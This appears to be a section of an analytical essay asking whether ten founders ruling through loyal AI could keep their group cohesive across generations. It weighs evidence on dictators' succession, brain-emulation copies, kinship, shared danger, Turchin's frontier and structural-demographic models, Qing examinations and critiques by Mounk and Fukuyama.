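It is unclear how reliable the figure is. Sandberg gave it in conversation, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who also cite it, describe the results as forthcoming. An average can also hide the cases that matter most here. If ending ageing gave a hundred dictators an average of four more years in power, each might get four, or one might get all 400. Data on mortal rulers can't show how long the most secure of them, perhaps including Stalin, would have stayed in power if they hadn't aged.

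The estimate is also based on dictators who had human guards and generals. Loyal machines would protect a ruler from many of the people who used to overthrow rulers, but they would protect him less from fellow commanders, who could give orders to the same machines. If Sandberg is even roughly right, ending aging would remove a fairly minor danger to these commanders and leave a larger one in place.

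Research on what happens after a dictator dies supports a similar conclusion. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports a study by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place through the following year in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent after every other kind of exit, including coups and civil wars. This comparison makes death in office look somewhat safer for a regime than it is, because a ruler who dies in office has usually built a regime strong enough to keep him there, while a coup is often an attack on the regime itself. One year is also a short time over which to judge stability. The European record, in which even natural deaths raised the risk of civil war, suggests that a succession can be dangerous, though less so than a coup.

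Caplan cares about succession for a different reason. He argues that it was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. A regime can survive its ruler's death and then do things he would have hated. So immortality might do more to preserve a ruler's policies than to keep his regime in power, and someone who wants to lock in values would care about the policies.

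The strongest argument that longer lives would keep a group of ten united is that the people who took risks for one another would still be there. Their trust might last, though they would also have much longer to fall out. AGI could also make social and technological change so fast that people lived through several historical eras in a few years. Founders could then face a century's worth of disputes before any of them turned seventy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that leaders may need unusual stability just to stay alive and in power for a natural lifespan.

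Meanwhile, their families would keep growing. If nobody died, and each founder and descendant had two children with an outsider, ten founders would have 140 living descendants after three generations and would still hold all ten seats.

### Copies as successors

A founder could also leave his seat to a copy of himself. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy based on brain emulations, in which an employer could train one emulation for a job and copy it a million times. If such copying were possible, the founder's copy would presumably have all his memories, including those of the danger he and the other nine had faced together.

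Shulman thinks that groups of copied emulations could become what he calls superorganisms, whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A government could test one emulation exhaustively, save it, and use billions of copies to staff its army, police and bureaucracy. Each copy would work for a short period, and a fresh one would replace it before experience could change its loyalties. Shulman notes that the same method could enforce a liberal constitution as easily as a permanent tyranny.

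A copy might agree to its own deletion because, like some people, it believes that it survives as long as someone with its memories and character does. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys his body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other copies might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Shulman also offers an argument that doesn't depend on either attitude. If a woman who cares only about her own future creates two copies of herself and cares about them equally, she has a selfish reason to change them before they separate so that they care about each other. Otherwise, each may harm the other for its own benefit.

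Shulman was more cautious thirteen years later, writing with Finnveden and Riedel. They warn that copies of one person could come into conflict, because human goals are partly about oneself and each copy would pursue its own happiness. They think modifying the copies or controlling them strictly might help, but they expect newly designed AI systems to arrive sooner and to be easier to give a chosen goal.

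If there is only one seat and a founder dies leaving two copies of himself, both would remember winning it, and neither would have a better claim. A copy would be an even closer rival than the relatives whom Ibn Khaldun's rulers feared, and copying would create claimants much faster than having children does. A founder could avoid this by leaving a single copy to be started after his death, but somebody would then have to control when it started and prevent anyone from ever starting a second.

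In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Hanson doubts that shared values would hold large organisations together. He observes that in nature and in human society, loyalty is strong in small units and weaker in large ones. As the parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting every difference could take a lot of work. Even shared values don't guarantee coordination. He thinks emulations could get most of the same benefits from property rights, contracts and trade, and that a copy could agree to the terms of its life before anyone created it.

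Hanson's point about size is more of a problem for an army of copies than for ten successors, since loyalty tends to work in groups of about ten. His alternative, contracts and property rights, is less useful to them because someone has to enforce it, so the commanders again face the question of whether to set up an AI that could overrule them.

Another of his objections applies even to a single successor. Constantly replacing workers with fresh copies of the same mind prevents them from adapting to their jobs. That may be tolerable for a guard, but a commander has to follow events. If a founder's copy restarted from the same saved state every morning, it would trust the other nine as much as the founder did on the day they won, and would know nothing of what they or their heirs had done since. If it kept its memories, it would be a more competent commander, but it could also accumulate grievances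 like anyone else.

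## First dispute: can cohesion be passed on?

A copy of a founder might trust the other nine because it would remember winning power beside them. A founder's daughter would not have that memory, so she and the other heirs would need another reason to stay united, such as family ties, a danger they face together, or an organisation that has trained them to act together.

### Family ties

Biologists measure relatedness by the share of genes that two people can expect to have in common through recent ancestors. It is 1/2 for siblings, 1/8 for first cousins, 1/32 for second cousins and 1/128 for third cousins. Parents pass on half their genes to each child, so every link between parent and child halves the share. Siblings are two links apart through their mother and two through their father, which gives 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. First cousins are four links apart through each of two shared grandparents,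 which gives 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8. Each further degree of cousinhood adds two links, which divides the share by four.

The biologist William Hamilton argued in 1964 that natural selection favours helping a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper. By this rule, a sibling has to gain more than twice what the helper loses, and a third cousin more than 128 times as much. People don't calculate this before backing a cousin in a quarrel, and Ibn Khaldun may be right that familiarity matters more than blood. But familiarity tends to weaken along with relatedness, since siblings usually share a home and third cousins may never have met.

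Family ties would do even less to unite the heirs of ten unrelated friends. If each founder has four grandchildren, as in the earlier example of forty, each grandchild has one sibling and two first cousins in the group and is unrelated to the other 36. Loyalty to kin would then divide the forty into ten families of four. The families could intermarry until everyone was some sort of cousin, but cousins in royal dynasties have often fought each other.

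Some societies have built a political system around the way kinship weakens. In what anthropologists call a segmentary lineage, people trace their descent from a common ancestor, and how closely two people are related determines who joins their quarrel. A Bedouin saying goes: "Me and my brothers against my cousins, me and my cousins against the world." Cousins stay out of a quarrel between brothers, but if a man quarrels with his cousin, each man's brothers support him. If an outsider attacks either man, the whole tribe may defend him, including distant cousins.

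Such a tribe can be formidable in war but divided in peacetime, because distant cousins cooperate only against someone even more distantly related. The system does stop small quarrels from spreading. But ten unrelated families have no common ancestor, and even a single clan would need an outsider to unite against, which rulers with an unbeatable army might not have.

### Shared danger

Unrelated people can come to feel like brothers if they suffer together. The University of Oxford's *Study finds brothers in arms 'bond like family'* (2014) describes a survey of 179 rebels from four battalions in the Libyan city of Misrata. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and his colleague Brian McQuinn carried it out as the 2011 war was ending. They measured identity fusion, a gut feeling of being one with a group. Each rebel looked at pictures in which the self and the group overlapped to different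 degrees, and chose the one that fitted best. Those who chose complete overlap counted as fused.

Among frontline fighters, 99 per cent were fused with their families, 97 per cent with their own battalion and 96 per cent with other battalions. When they had to say which group they were closest to, 45 per cent chose their battalion over their family. Only 28 per cent of those who did other work, such as driving ambulances or servicing vehicles, made the same choice.

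Only 1 per cent of those surveyed were fused with Libyans who supported the revolution but had not joined a battalion. In The Conversation's *Libyan bands of brothers show how deeply humans bond in adversity*, Whitehouse explains that the fighters thought non-combatants could not understand what they had been through, and that this may have led to distrust after the war. The founders' children would be much like those supporters. Each founder would presumably love his own children, but he would also have to share power with the other founders' children.

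The survey can't show that danger created the bond, because the people most attached to their comrades may have been the most likely to end up at the front. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences*, by Whitehouse's group, approaches this problem with a mathematical model in which people's cooperation depends on what they have been through together. It showed how loyalty that demands great sacrifice could evolve among unrelated people. The group then tested the model's predictions on military veterans, members of college fraternities and sororities, football fans, martial artists and twins. Shared dysphoric (painful or distressing) experiences produced fusion, which could make people willing to sacrifice themselves. If loyalty depends on having shared such experiences, the founders cannot pass it on to their heirs.

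It also did not keep Libya's revolutionaries united for long. McQuinn recounts on the politics site Good Authority that in July 2014 three of Misrata's largest battalions attacked a coalition based in Zintan, another town with revolutionary battalions. Misrata's roughly 200 other groups stayed out at first, but joined after air strikes killed 70 Misratan fighters. Many commanders told McQuinn that they had not wanted this war but could not stand aside while their comrades were dying. Some suspected that the leaders of the attack had counted on this reaction. The bond within Misrata had lasted three years, and it made the war bigger. In a very close group, a few members may be able to commit everyone to a fight that most would have avoided.

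Fusion may fade even in people who lived through the danger, though psychologists long regarded it as almost irreversible. Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues (2025), in *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, asked 22,826 people in Spain between 2017 and 2022 how fused they felt with their country, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was about 2.3 before the pandemic, 2.72 in 2020, 2.43 in 2021 and 2.21 in 2022. They also surveyed 1,479 people in Ukraine about fusion with their country, using a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.71 shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion, 0.89 soon after it began and 0.72 eight months later, while the war continued.

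Each survey had different respondents, and none of the samples was representative. Feeling at one with a country of millions is also different from feeling at one with nine comrades, and a small group may well keep its bond for longer. Still, the Ukrainian figures are some evidence against the idea that a common danger unites people for as long as it lasts.

Reminders seem to revive the feeling a little. In an experiment by the same team, Spaniards who had just described the hardest months of the pandemic scored 2.59 on average, compared with 2.37 for those who had described a journey to work or college. Anniversaries and memorials might therefore help founders stay close. But the participants were recalling something they had lived through, and a granddaughter who hears the founders' story every year may know it perfectly without sharing the feeling.

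*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) is more encouraging about how long the effects of danger last. It reanalyses 16 studies that compared people who had suffered more wartime violence with people who had suffered less. Some of the studies used games in which players divided money with a stranger or paid into a common pot. Exposure to violence made people more generous and cooperative towards members of their own village or group by about 0.25 standard deviations, enough to put an average person ahead of roughly 60 per cent of those less exposed. The change towards outsiders was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect across all the measures, which also included voting, trust and membership of local groups, was 0.07 to 0.08.

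In Sierra Leone, for example, civil war victims were still 23 percentage points less selfish than others towards people from their own village eight years after the violence, but no less selfish towards people from a distant village. The studies followed people for up to about thirteen years, and the effects did not shrink over time. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results from Spain and Ukraine, because a person can keep treating his neighbours well long after he stops feeling united with his country.

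But the kind of danger matters. In Tajikistan's civil war, neighbours often fought neighbours, and thirteen years later the people who had suffered more violence trusted others in their village less. Heirs who lived through a purge would also have been in danger from one another, rather than from a common enemy as the ten founders might have been.

Bauer and colleagues also cite evidence that the effects are strongest in people who experienced violence as children or teenagers. An heir who was twelve during the founders' struggle might be shaped by it in a way that a sister born ten years later would not. There is much less evidence about people born after the violence. One of the studies asked almost 39,000 people in 35 countries about their own, their parents' and their grandparents' experience of war. Those with a personal or family history of war took part more in community groups and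 collective action but trusted central government less. Because the study counted the family's experiences together with the respondent's own, it can't show how much, if anything, parents passed on.

### Turchin's frontier

If danger binds only the people who face it, a ruling group might stay cohesive by never becoming safe. Turchin put a version of this idea into equations in *Historical Dynamics* (2003). He argued that solidarity grows on frontiers where the edge of an empire is also a boundary between peoples who differ sharply, because groups that cannot cooperate there do not survive. Let S be a group's solidarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

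- Near such a frontier, dS/dt = r₀S(1 − S).
- Away from it, dS/dt = −δS.

Here r₀ sets how fast solidarity can grow, and δ is the rate at which it decays. On the frontier, growth is slow while solidarity is low, fastest when S is 0.5, and slow again as S approaches 1. When the group is safe, it loses the same proportion of its solidarity each year. If δ were, for illustration, 2 per cent, a group that started at 0.8 would fall to about 0.44 after thirty years, 0.24 after sixty and 0.13 after ninety. This looks much like the three-generation decline Ibn Khaldun described.

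For an empire as a whole, Turchin used a single equation:

dS/dt = r₀(1 − A/2b)S(1 − S)

Solidarity grows while the size of the empire (A) is less than twice the width of the frontier zone (b), and shrinks once A is greater than 2b. An empire that wins its wars pushes the frontier away from its centre, so conquest eventually weakens the solidarity that made it possible.

These equations have no term for memory or descent. Founders who retire to a safe capital lose solidarity, and grandchildren who live on the frontier gain it. A group that has lost solidarity can recover it, provided that S has not fallen to zero. On this theory, each generation can build its own cohesion if an enemy is nearby, but cannot inherit it.

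Turchin tested the theory on Europe. According to Hanson's *Cycles of War & Empire*, 33 of 43 frontier situations (77 per cent) gave rise to a large empire, compared with 4 of 57 situations away from a frontier (7 per cent). A difference this large is unlikely to be chance. But the test concerns where empires begin, and gives no direct evidence about whether solidarity decays in a safe capital, or how quickly.

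### Revolutionary regimes after their founders

Revolutionary governments often live with something like a permanent frontier. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the opening chapter of *Revolution and Dictatorship*, Levitsky and Way (2022) count 20 of the 355 autocracies since 1900 as products of social revolution. They define this as a movement from outside the state overthrowing the old regime by force and then trying to remake society. Among the revolutionary regimes, 71 per cent lasted thirty years or more, compared with 19 per cent of the others. The difference remained after they controlled for wealth, growth, oil and type of regime.

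Levitsky and Way explain this by the enemies that revolutions make. A new government seizes property, attacks the old religion or tries to spread its revolution abroad, and is soon at war. Some governments fall as a result, as the Khmer Rouge did after provoking Vietnam to invade Cambodia. Those that survive emerge with a loyal army, few rivals in society, and an elite that regards defection as treason. Revolutionaries in Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau abandoned many of their radical policies and avoided most of this conflict, and their regimes were more prone to splits and coups. This supports the view that danger creates cohesion, but three cases are not many, and these revolutionaries also lacked a shared ideology.

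Here, as in Levitsky and Way's work, an elite is cohesive if its senior members rarely go over to the opposition, even in a crisis, though they may still fight each other for power. Stalin purged 90 per cent of his top military officers in 1937 and 1938 without a challenge from the army, and Levitsky and Way treat purges like this, which cause no split, as signs of high cohesion. Trotsky, a civil war hero who despised Stalin, had earlier pledged loyalty to the group that excluded him, partly because he and other dissidents feared dividing the party while foreign powers threatened it. So the loyalty that keeps a group from splitting can also make it easier for one member to take over. When ten founders are this loyal to their group, nine of them may find it very hard to resist the tenth taking it over.

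Levitsky and Way agree with Ibn Khaldun that cohesion later fades, and they think elite cohesion wears away fastest of all the strengths a revolution gives a regime. It weakens as threats recede and the founders die, since the founders believe more strongly in the cause and have a prestige that nobody can inherit. In 1989, veterans of the Long March of the 1930s did much to unite China's leaders behind the crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests. Later leaders stay together more out of ambition and for the jobs and favours the party can give them. They are also more likely to desert in a crisis, so the regime depends more on economic growth.

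Yet many of these regimes outlived their founders by decades. The Soviet regime lasted 74 years and Mexico's 85, and the Communist parties of China, Vietnam and Cuba still rule. Their established ways of choosing leaders and making decisions together limited conflict after the revolutionary generation had gone, and their security services remained large and obedient. A ruling party can also persuade the losers of a power struggle to stay by giving them hope of promotion later, but ten families holding ten seats for life would have very few promotions to offer.

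Organisation doesn't seem to work nearly as well without the struggle. Levitsky and Way find that revolutionary party regimes were less than half as likely to collapse in a given year as other regimes with ruling parties. Some revolutionaries began without a strong party. Cuba's Communist Party was founded six years after the revolution and held its first congress in 1975. Founders who had never faced danger together might copy a revolutionary party's committees and rule books and benefit much less from them.

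### One death and a whole generation

When a dictator dies in office, 87 per cent of regimes survive the first year. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor report that 76 per cent of these regimes were still in power after five years, compared with 32 per cent after other kinds of exit. Coups occurred in 6 per cent of the years in which a ruler died in office, and in 32 per cent of the years in which one left by other means. These figures might seem to show that the passing of founders hardly matters.

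They attribute this to the ruler's supporters, who are still there after he dies. These supporters had backed him until the end, often for a long time, and could all lose their privileges in a fight over his place. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the constitution required power to pass to the chairman of the Senate. The elite ignored this rule and gave power to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, yet it stayed together and the regime survived. Organisation probably still helps, since 22 per cent of highly personal dictatorships collapsed when the ruler died, compared with 6 per cent of those with stronger institutions.

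*When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examines what happens when one leader dies and nearly everyone around him remains, whereas Levitsky and Way's claim is about what happens when everyone who shared the struggle has gone. Ten founders form 45 pairs of comrades. After one death, 36 pairs remain, and the survivors can still rely on one another. After five deaths only 10 pairs remain, and after nine there are none. A regime could therefore survive almost every individual death and still be much less cohesive by the end.

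A regime's survival also does not show that the founders' heirs stayed united. China and the Soviet Union mostly filled their highest posts with officials who had risen through the party, not with the founders' children, so their history is better evidence that an organisation can outlast a generation than that a group of families can.

### Fathers and sons

Memories of fighting each other may restrain people even after memories of fighting side by side are gone. In *Secular Cycles*, Turchin and Nefedov find waves of disorder every 40 to 60 years, or about two generations, which they call the fathers-and-sons cycle. In their example from the Roman Republic, given by Slate Star Codex, three waves began 42 years apart: limited violence around the death of the reformer Tiberius Gracchus in 133 BC, civil war from 91 to 82 BC, and much larger civil wars from 49 to 27 BC.

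Turchin explains the pattern with a model based on the spread of disease. At first most people are "naive", with no experience of civil violence, and a few are radicals. The radicals convert their friends, and their attacks radicalize people on the other side. As the violence gets worse, some people become "moderates", who want peace above all else and suppress the radicals. The moderates keep the peace while they are alive. A man who has fought in a civil war may restrain his sons, but he probably won't live to restrain his grandsons. As the moderates die, naive people replace them and the process can start again.

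On this account, restraint returns after each round of bloodshed, whereas Ibn Khaldun's dynasties only get weaker. It also suggests that ten founders who had never fought each other would have no memory of bloodshed to hand on, so their children could be as careless about conflict as the grandchildren of people who lived through a civil war. But forgetting is probably not enough by itself to cause serious violence, since in the prosperous phases of Turchin and Nefedov's longer cycle, the same waves may produce nothing worse than protests and small rebellions.

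Slate Star Codex praises the quantity of data in the book but raises the concern that its authors had many choices to make, such as which statistics to use for each country. Any cycle length from 40 to 60 years also counts as a success, so a disorderly period will often fall in roughly the right place by chance.

### Decay or selection?

Hanson has a simpler explanation for why ruling groups lose cohesion. Founders of empires won a hard competition in which cohesion was an enormous advantage, so they must have been exceptionally cohesive. If cohesion then drifts at random from one generation to the next, it will usually move back towards the ordinary level, even without luxury or fading memories. Hanson compares this to the way harmful mutations build up in a species when nothing removes them.

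Suppose a group's cohesion is the total of two dice, and only groups that throw 12 win power. If their heirs throw both dice again, they will average 7, although nothing has eroded the group's cohesion. If upbringing or organisation lets the heirs keep one six and rethrow only the other die, they will average 9.5. In both cases, anyone who studied only the winners would see a sharp fall after the founders and might blame it on comfort. The groups that never won power would show no such fall, but historians seldom know much about them.

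The dice example offers one way to tell the explanations apart. Heirs who keep one six will average 9.5 in every later generation, while a decaying group will keep getting worse. But real cohesion probably drifts gradually, as Hanson supposes, and gradual drift towards the average looks very much like Turchin's decay. A reader of Hanson's post objected that a return to the average can't explain why cohesion rises again, as it does in Turchin's cycles. Hanson's own answer is that civil wars may favour the more cohesive factions, and that people may be inclined to unite during and after a big war.

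Levitsky and Way consider whether some earlier condition might cause both revolutions and durable regimes. They reply that revolutions happen where states are weak or collapsing, which ought to make the next regime less durable. This is a good answer for countries but a weaker one for movements, because a disciplined movement is more likely both to win a revolution and to keep power afterwards. Their history of the Bolsheviks is more helpful, because it shows that the party had loose discipline and much internal conflict when it took power, so at least some of its later cohesion must have developed afterwards.

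Selection also can't explain why Spaniards felt closer to their country in 2020 and less close two years later, since nobody had to win anything to take part in the survey. So danger does seem to bind the people who face it, at least for a time, but there is very little evidence that their children inherit the bond. Some revolutionary regimes have instead passed on an organisation in which ambitious people do better by staying than by leaving, though even this has worked best where the organisation grew out of a war.

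The two explanations would call for different precautions. If comfort weakens cohesion, the founders might give their heirs a difficult task to do together. If the founders were simply exceptional, hardship would not make ordinary heirs like them, and the group would do better to choose successors who already work well together. It cannot do that if seats pass automatically to the eldest child. Ten people who came to command a superintelligence mainly because their company had the best engineers may never have been exceptionally cohesive, in which case their heirs would have less cohesion to lose.

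## Second dispute: do surplus claimants cause conflict?

Heirs who feel little for one another may still keep the peace if there is a position for each of them. Structural-demographic theory predicts conflict when claimants outnumber positions, and its supporters have applied it to states from the Roman Republic to the present-day United States. A convincing test would count claimants and positions directly and include societies that stayed at peace despite a large surplus of claimants.

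Few studies come close to this. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviewed 127 works in the field Turchin founded, 35 of which dealt mainly with structural-demographic theory. Sixteen applied the theory to particular cases, but only two were designed to test it. Most of the applications reported a good fit without specifying what would have counted as a bad one. Turchin and a colleague ran one of the two tests and concluded that the theory had passed, while an outsider ran the other and concluded that it had failed.

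### The fall of the Qing

The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912, is a promising case because it chose many of its officials by examination, and historians know how many people competed. Candidates first had to pass a provincial examination. They could then sit the metropolitan examination, which led to the highest degree, the *jinshi*. Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues (2023), in *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China*, a team that includes Turchin, give these figures for the metropolitan examination, from which the last column follows:

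| Year | Candidates | Degrees awarded | Candidates per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1691 | 2,500 | 154 | 16 |
| 1737 | 5,000 | 321 | 16 |
| 1742 | 5,993 | 310 | 19 |
| 1850 | 6,000 | 209 | 29 |
| 1890 | 6,000 | 328 | 18 |

Competition also grew at lower levels. In Beijing's provincial examination, the number of candidates rose from 6,000 in 1654 to 13,000 in 1874, while the pass rate fell from 4.6 to 1.8 per cent. The number of officials fell from 2,071 in 1764 to 1,790 in 1871, though the population roughly doubled over about the same period. Short of money, the state also sold more than 315,000 degrees between 1820 and 1850, which created more claimants.

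The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that began in 1850, killed more than 20 million people. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, had failed the civil examinations four times, and his cousin Hong Rengan five times. Almost all the other top leaders had also failed repeatedly. Their failures fit Turchin's description of a counter-elite but are weaker evidence for his theory than they seem, because so few candidates passed that nearly any educated rebel leader would have failed, whether or not failing led him to rebel.

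The statistical evidence is more informative. Orlandi and colleagues calculated the Political Stress Index for each decade from 1640 to 1910 and compared it with the number of years of internal war, using a list of 57 conflicts. The index accounted for about half of the variation in internal war, and it predicted war best one decade ahead. Droughts, famines and foreign wars had no significant relationship with internal war. It would have counted against the theory if the index had risen only after the rebellions started, or if droughts had predicted them better.

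This is a respectable result for the index as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about claimants. Orlandi and colleagues had no yearly count of people who wanted office, so they measured competition within the elite by the total population per *jinshi* degree. They measured popular hardship by the population per unit of farmland. Both figures rise when the population grows, and China's population more than tripled between 1700 and 1850. This makes it hard to tell whether rebellions followed from a surplus of scholars, a shortage of land or something else that came with a larger population.

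The measure also assumes that the number of would-be officials grows in step with the population. But about 6,000 people sat the metropolitan examination in both 1742 and 1850, even though the population had grown. This is probably because the provinces passed roughly the same number of candidates each time, so unsuccessful candidates accumulated at the lower levels, far from supreme power.

The comparison covered only 28 decades, and the researchers filled gaps in the records with smooth curves between the known values, which makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. The elite factor, the part of the index most relevant to a small ruling group, predicted war less well on its own than the full index did.

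### A forecast that came true

In 2010 Turchin predicted in the journal *Nature* that the following decade would probably bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, checked the prediction against a database of riots and anti-government demonstrations that ran to 2018. Both became about ten times as frequent in the United States and rose sharply in Britain. Trends in France, Italy and Spain were similar, though nobody had yet built a full model for those countries.

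Turchin deserves credit for the forecast because it could easily have failed. Violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, so anyone extending the trend would have predicted a calm decade. The new unrest was fairly mild, however. Peaceful demonstrations in the United States outnumbered riots by about five to one after 2010, whereas riots had been more common in the late 1960s.

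It is much less clear that a surplus of claimants explains the forecast's success. Turchin and Korotayev calculated the size and income of the American elite from workers' wages, using the equations described earlier, rather than counting its members. Their index would have risen just as much if wages had lagged behind the economy but no surplus of claimants had appeared. The forecast therefore tests whether low relative wages, public debt and distrust of government come before unrest, but not whether disappointed claimants are the link between them.

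The fathers-and-sons cycle predicted the same thing. In that cycle, American violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970 and was due to peak again around 2020. Turchin and Korotayev left the cycle out of their model and expected it only to make matters worse. But someone who believed in the cycle and rejected elite overproduction could also claim to have made the right prediction.

The theory also relies on the cycle to explain why American riots peaked in the late 1960s, when by Turchin's own estimate the elite was shrinking as a share of the population. Another peak was due around 1820, and the theory attributes its absence to unusually good conditions. Each explanation may be right, but together they make it hard to say which pattern of American riots would have refuted the theory.

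A structural-demographic forecast for Japan, published in September 2025, runs to 2050. It too can be proved wrong, since it was made before the events it predicts, but no one will be able to judge it for many years.

### Counting the American elite

*The structural-demographic theory revisited* (Georgescu, 2023) replaces the forecast's calculated figures for the elite with measured ones. Turchin's model implies that as relative wages fall, the elite grows and its average income rises, then declines after a peak around 1987. A steady fall in measured elite incomes after that date would have supported the theory.

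Georgescu did not find this. The richest fifth of households received a steadily larger share of national income. The share of households with more than $150,000 a year (in 2020 dollars) did grow, as the theory requires, but the number of law students per head was roughly level until 2009 and then fell. When Georgescu calculated the Political Stress Index from the household figures, the index stayed flat throughout, including during the decade of unrest that Turchin had predicted. A second version, which used law students and the pay of new law graduates and began only in 2006, was also mostly flat.

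The income measure is not an entirely fair test of Turchin's theory, because the richest fifth is always a fifth of households. Its share of income cannot show what happens when a growing elite divides its income among more people. The figures on law students don't have this problem, but they count people entering the profession, and the total number of lawyers can keep rising for decades while enrolment stays level. Turchin's figures show 1.5 lawyers per thousand Americans in 1970 and 4 in 2010. But fewer people were studying law during the 2010s, and by 2019 new law graduates earned about 50% more than before the 2008 financial crisis. These trends are hard to reconcile with a theory that blames the unrest of those years on a worsening surplus of lawyers.

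Georgescu also disputes why wages lagged, attributing most of the change to automation and relatively little to an oversupply of workers. This matters for economic policy but not much for the question about claimants. If low wages make some people rich enough to want office, the cause of the low wages doesn't change that. Georgescu accepts that the theory has support in pre-industrial societies and rejects it only for industrial ones.

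### Pressure without collapse

Turchin and Korotayev argue that theories like theirs must mostly be tested on past cases that played no part in building the theory, since civil wars can't be rerun. They list about twenty cases, including the Wars of the Roses in England, the French Revolution and the Arab Spring in Egypt. Because nearly all of these are crises, the list can show that a surplus of claimants often comes before a crisis, but not how often there is a surplus and no crisis follows. In the same way, a study of only hospital patients can't show how many people with a cough never need a hospital.

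The largest collection of cases has the same limitation. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Hoyer, Holder and colleagues describe a database of 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age. They found that the consequences of these crises, such as war, epidemics or constitutional reform, did not tend to occur together and were largely unpredictable. They concluded that there is no typical crisis. If civil war and epidemics had regularly appeared together, for example, that would have counted against this conclusion. Because the finding is about consequences, it neither supports nor refutes the claim that surplus claimants help to cause crises.

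Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Crises Averted*, examine four societies that came under the usual pressures and escaped the worst: early Republican Rome, England in the first half of the nineteenth century, Russia under Alexander II, and the United States in the Progressive Era. They compare the general pattern to a ginkgo leaf, with similar pressures as the narrow stem and the wide range of outcomes as the fan. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna where several of the team work, adds that foreign threats encouraged some elites to accept reform, and that Rome and England could send parts of their populations abroad. Russia avoided a civil war in the nineteenth century but had a revolution in 1917. The four cases show that people can sometimes relieve the pressure, but the theory is now harder to refute because it allows a surplus to end in collapse, a minor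 uprising or reform. Only a society that had a large, measured surplus for a long time and showed no sign of crisis at all would count against it.

### Who belongs to the elite?

Whether the United States has a surplus elite depends heavily on whether one counts high earners, law students or another group. In Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk argues that the theory benefits from this ambiguity, because Turchin sometimes uses "elite" broadly, for people with high incomes or even everyone with a degree, and sometimes narrowly, for holders of rare positions such as elected office. Francis Fukuyama made much the same complaint in his 2023 review of Turchin's *End Times*. He observed that Turchin's modern elite can be the top 1 per cent, the top 10 per cent or any professional with a degree, which makes a surplus easy to find in almost any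 period.

Mounk then argues that the theory doesn't fit the United States under either meaning. If the elite is defined broadly, its members are mostly getting what they hoped for. When he wrote, the median income was $117,600 for households headed by someone with a bachelor's degree and $80,610 for all households. Only about 5 per cent of recent graduates were unemployed. Many worked in jobs that didn't require a degree, but this was no more common than it had been three decades earlier.

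If the elite is defined narrowly, there has always been a surplus of claimants. Far more people have wanted to be famous novelists or professors than could succeed, so a surplus can hardly explain why politics became unstable when it did. Most who fail also find decent work elsewhere. Mounk's most damaging objection is that a historian who can't find a permanent post has little in common with Steve Bannon or Kash Patel, two prominent allies of Donald Trump, and that most of Trump's new supporters were working-class voters who had never expected to join the elite.

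Mounk also questions Turchin's use of riot data. Turchin had argued that instability grew in four northern states during the second half of the nineteenth century, but according to Mounk, Turchin's own record of riots and similar events there peaks between about 1825 and 1835 and then falls quickly, whereas the model predicts a rise in the 1850s and 1860s. One could reply that riots are a poor measure of instability in a decade that ended in civil war, but the forecast for 2010–2020 succeeded by the same measure, so Turchin can't easily dismiss it only where it contradicts his model.

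A review of *End Times* in the magazine Compact adds that some elite positions, such as seats in Congress, are fixed in number, while others, such as chief executive and lobbyist, are not. Turchin cites the rise in candidates who spend at least $1 million of their own money on a campaign, from one in the whole of the 1990s to 36 in 2020. The reviewer suggests this could equally show that rich Americans now find it easier to enter politics. The reviewer also notes that some of Turchin's rebels were never shut out of anything. Fidel Castro was a successful law student and lawyer from a wealthy family, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson was an heir with a flourishing career.

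None of these critics denies that disappointed graduates can be dangerous. Fukuyama and Mounk credit this idea to Samuel Huntington, who argued in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) that rapid modernisation educates people faster than the economy can employ them. South Korea's literacy rate rose from 22 per cent in 1945 to 88 per cent in 1970, and in 1960 its law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. Huntington thought that the more education discontented people had, the more extreme their politics became. He argued that alienated university graduates prepare revolutions, while those who left school earlier plan coups or cause smaller disturbances.

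Huntington's and Turchin's arguments lead to different predictions about rich countries. If conflict comes from modernising too fast, as Huntington argues, it should fade once the economy catches up. Turchin expects it to return whenever the elite outgrows the positions available to it, however rich the country is. Egypt was not rich, and its graduates could not find work before the 2011 revolution, so it is good evidence for both arguments. The predictions differ for the United States, where the evidence for Turchin is weakest.

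Turchin has a partial answer to Mounk's objection that American graduates are doing well. In a 2023 blog post, he pointed out that the starting salaries of new lawyers fall into two groups. About a quarter were around $190,000 and about half were around $60,000, with almost nobody in between. Many of the lower-paid lawyers also owed $160,000 or more. A profession can therefore look prosperous on average while half its new members fail to get what they trained for. This answers the objection for lawyers, but not for graduates in general.

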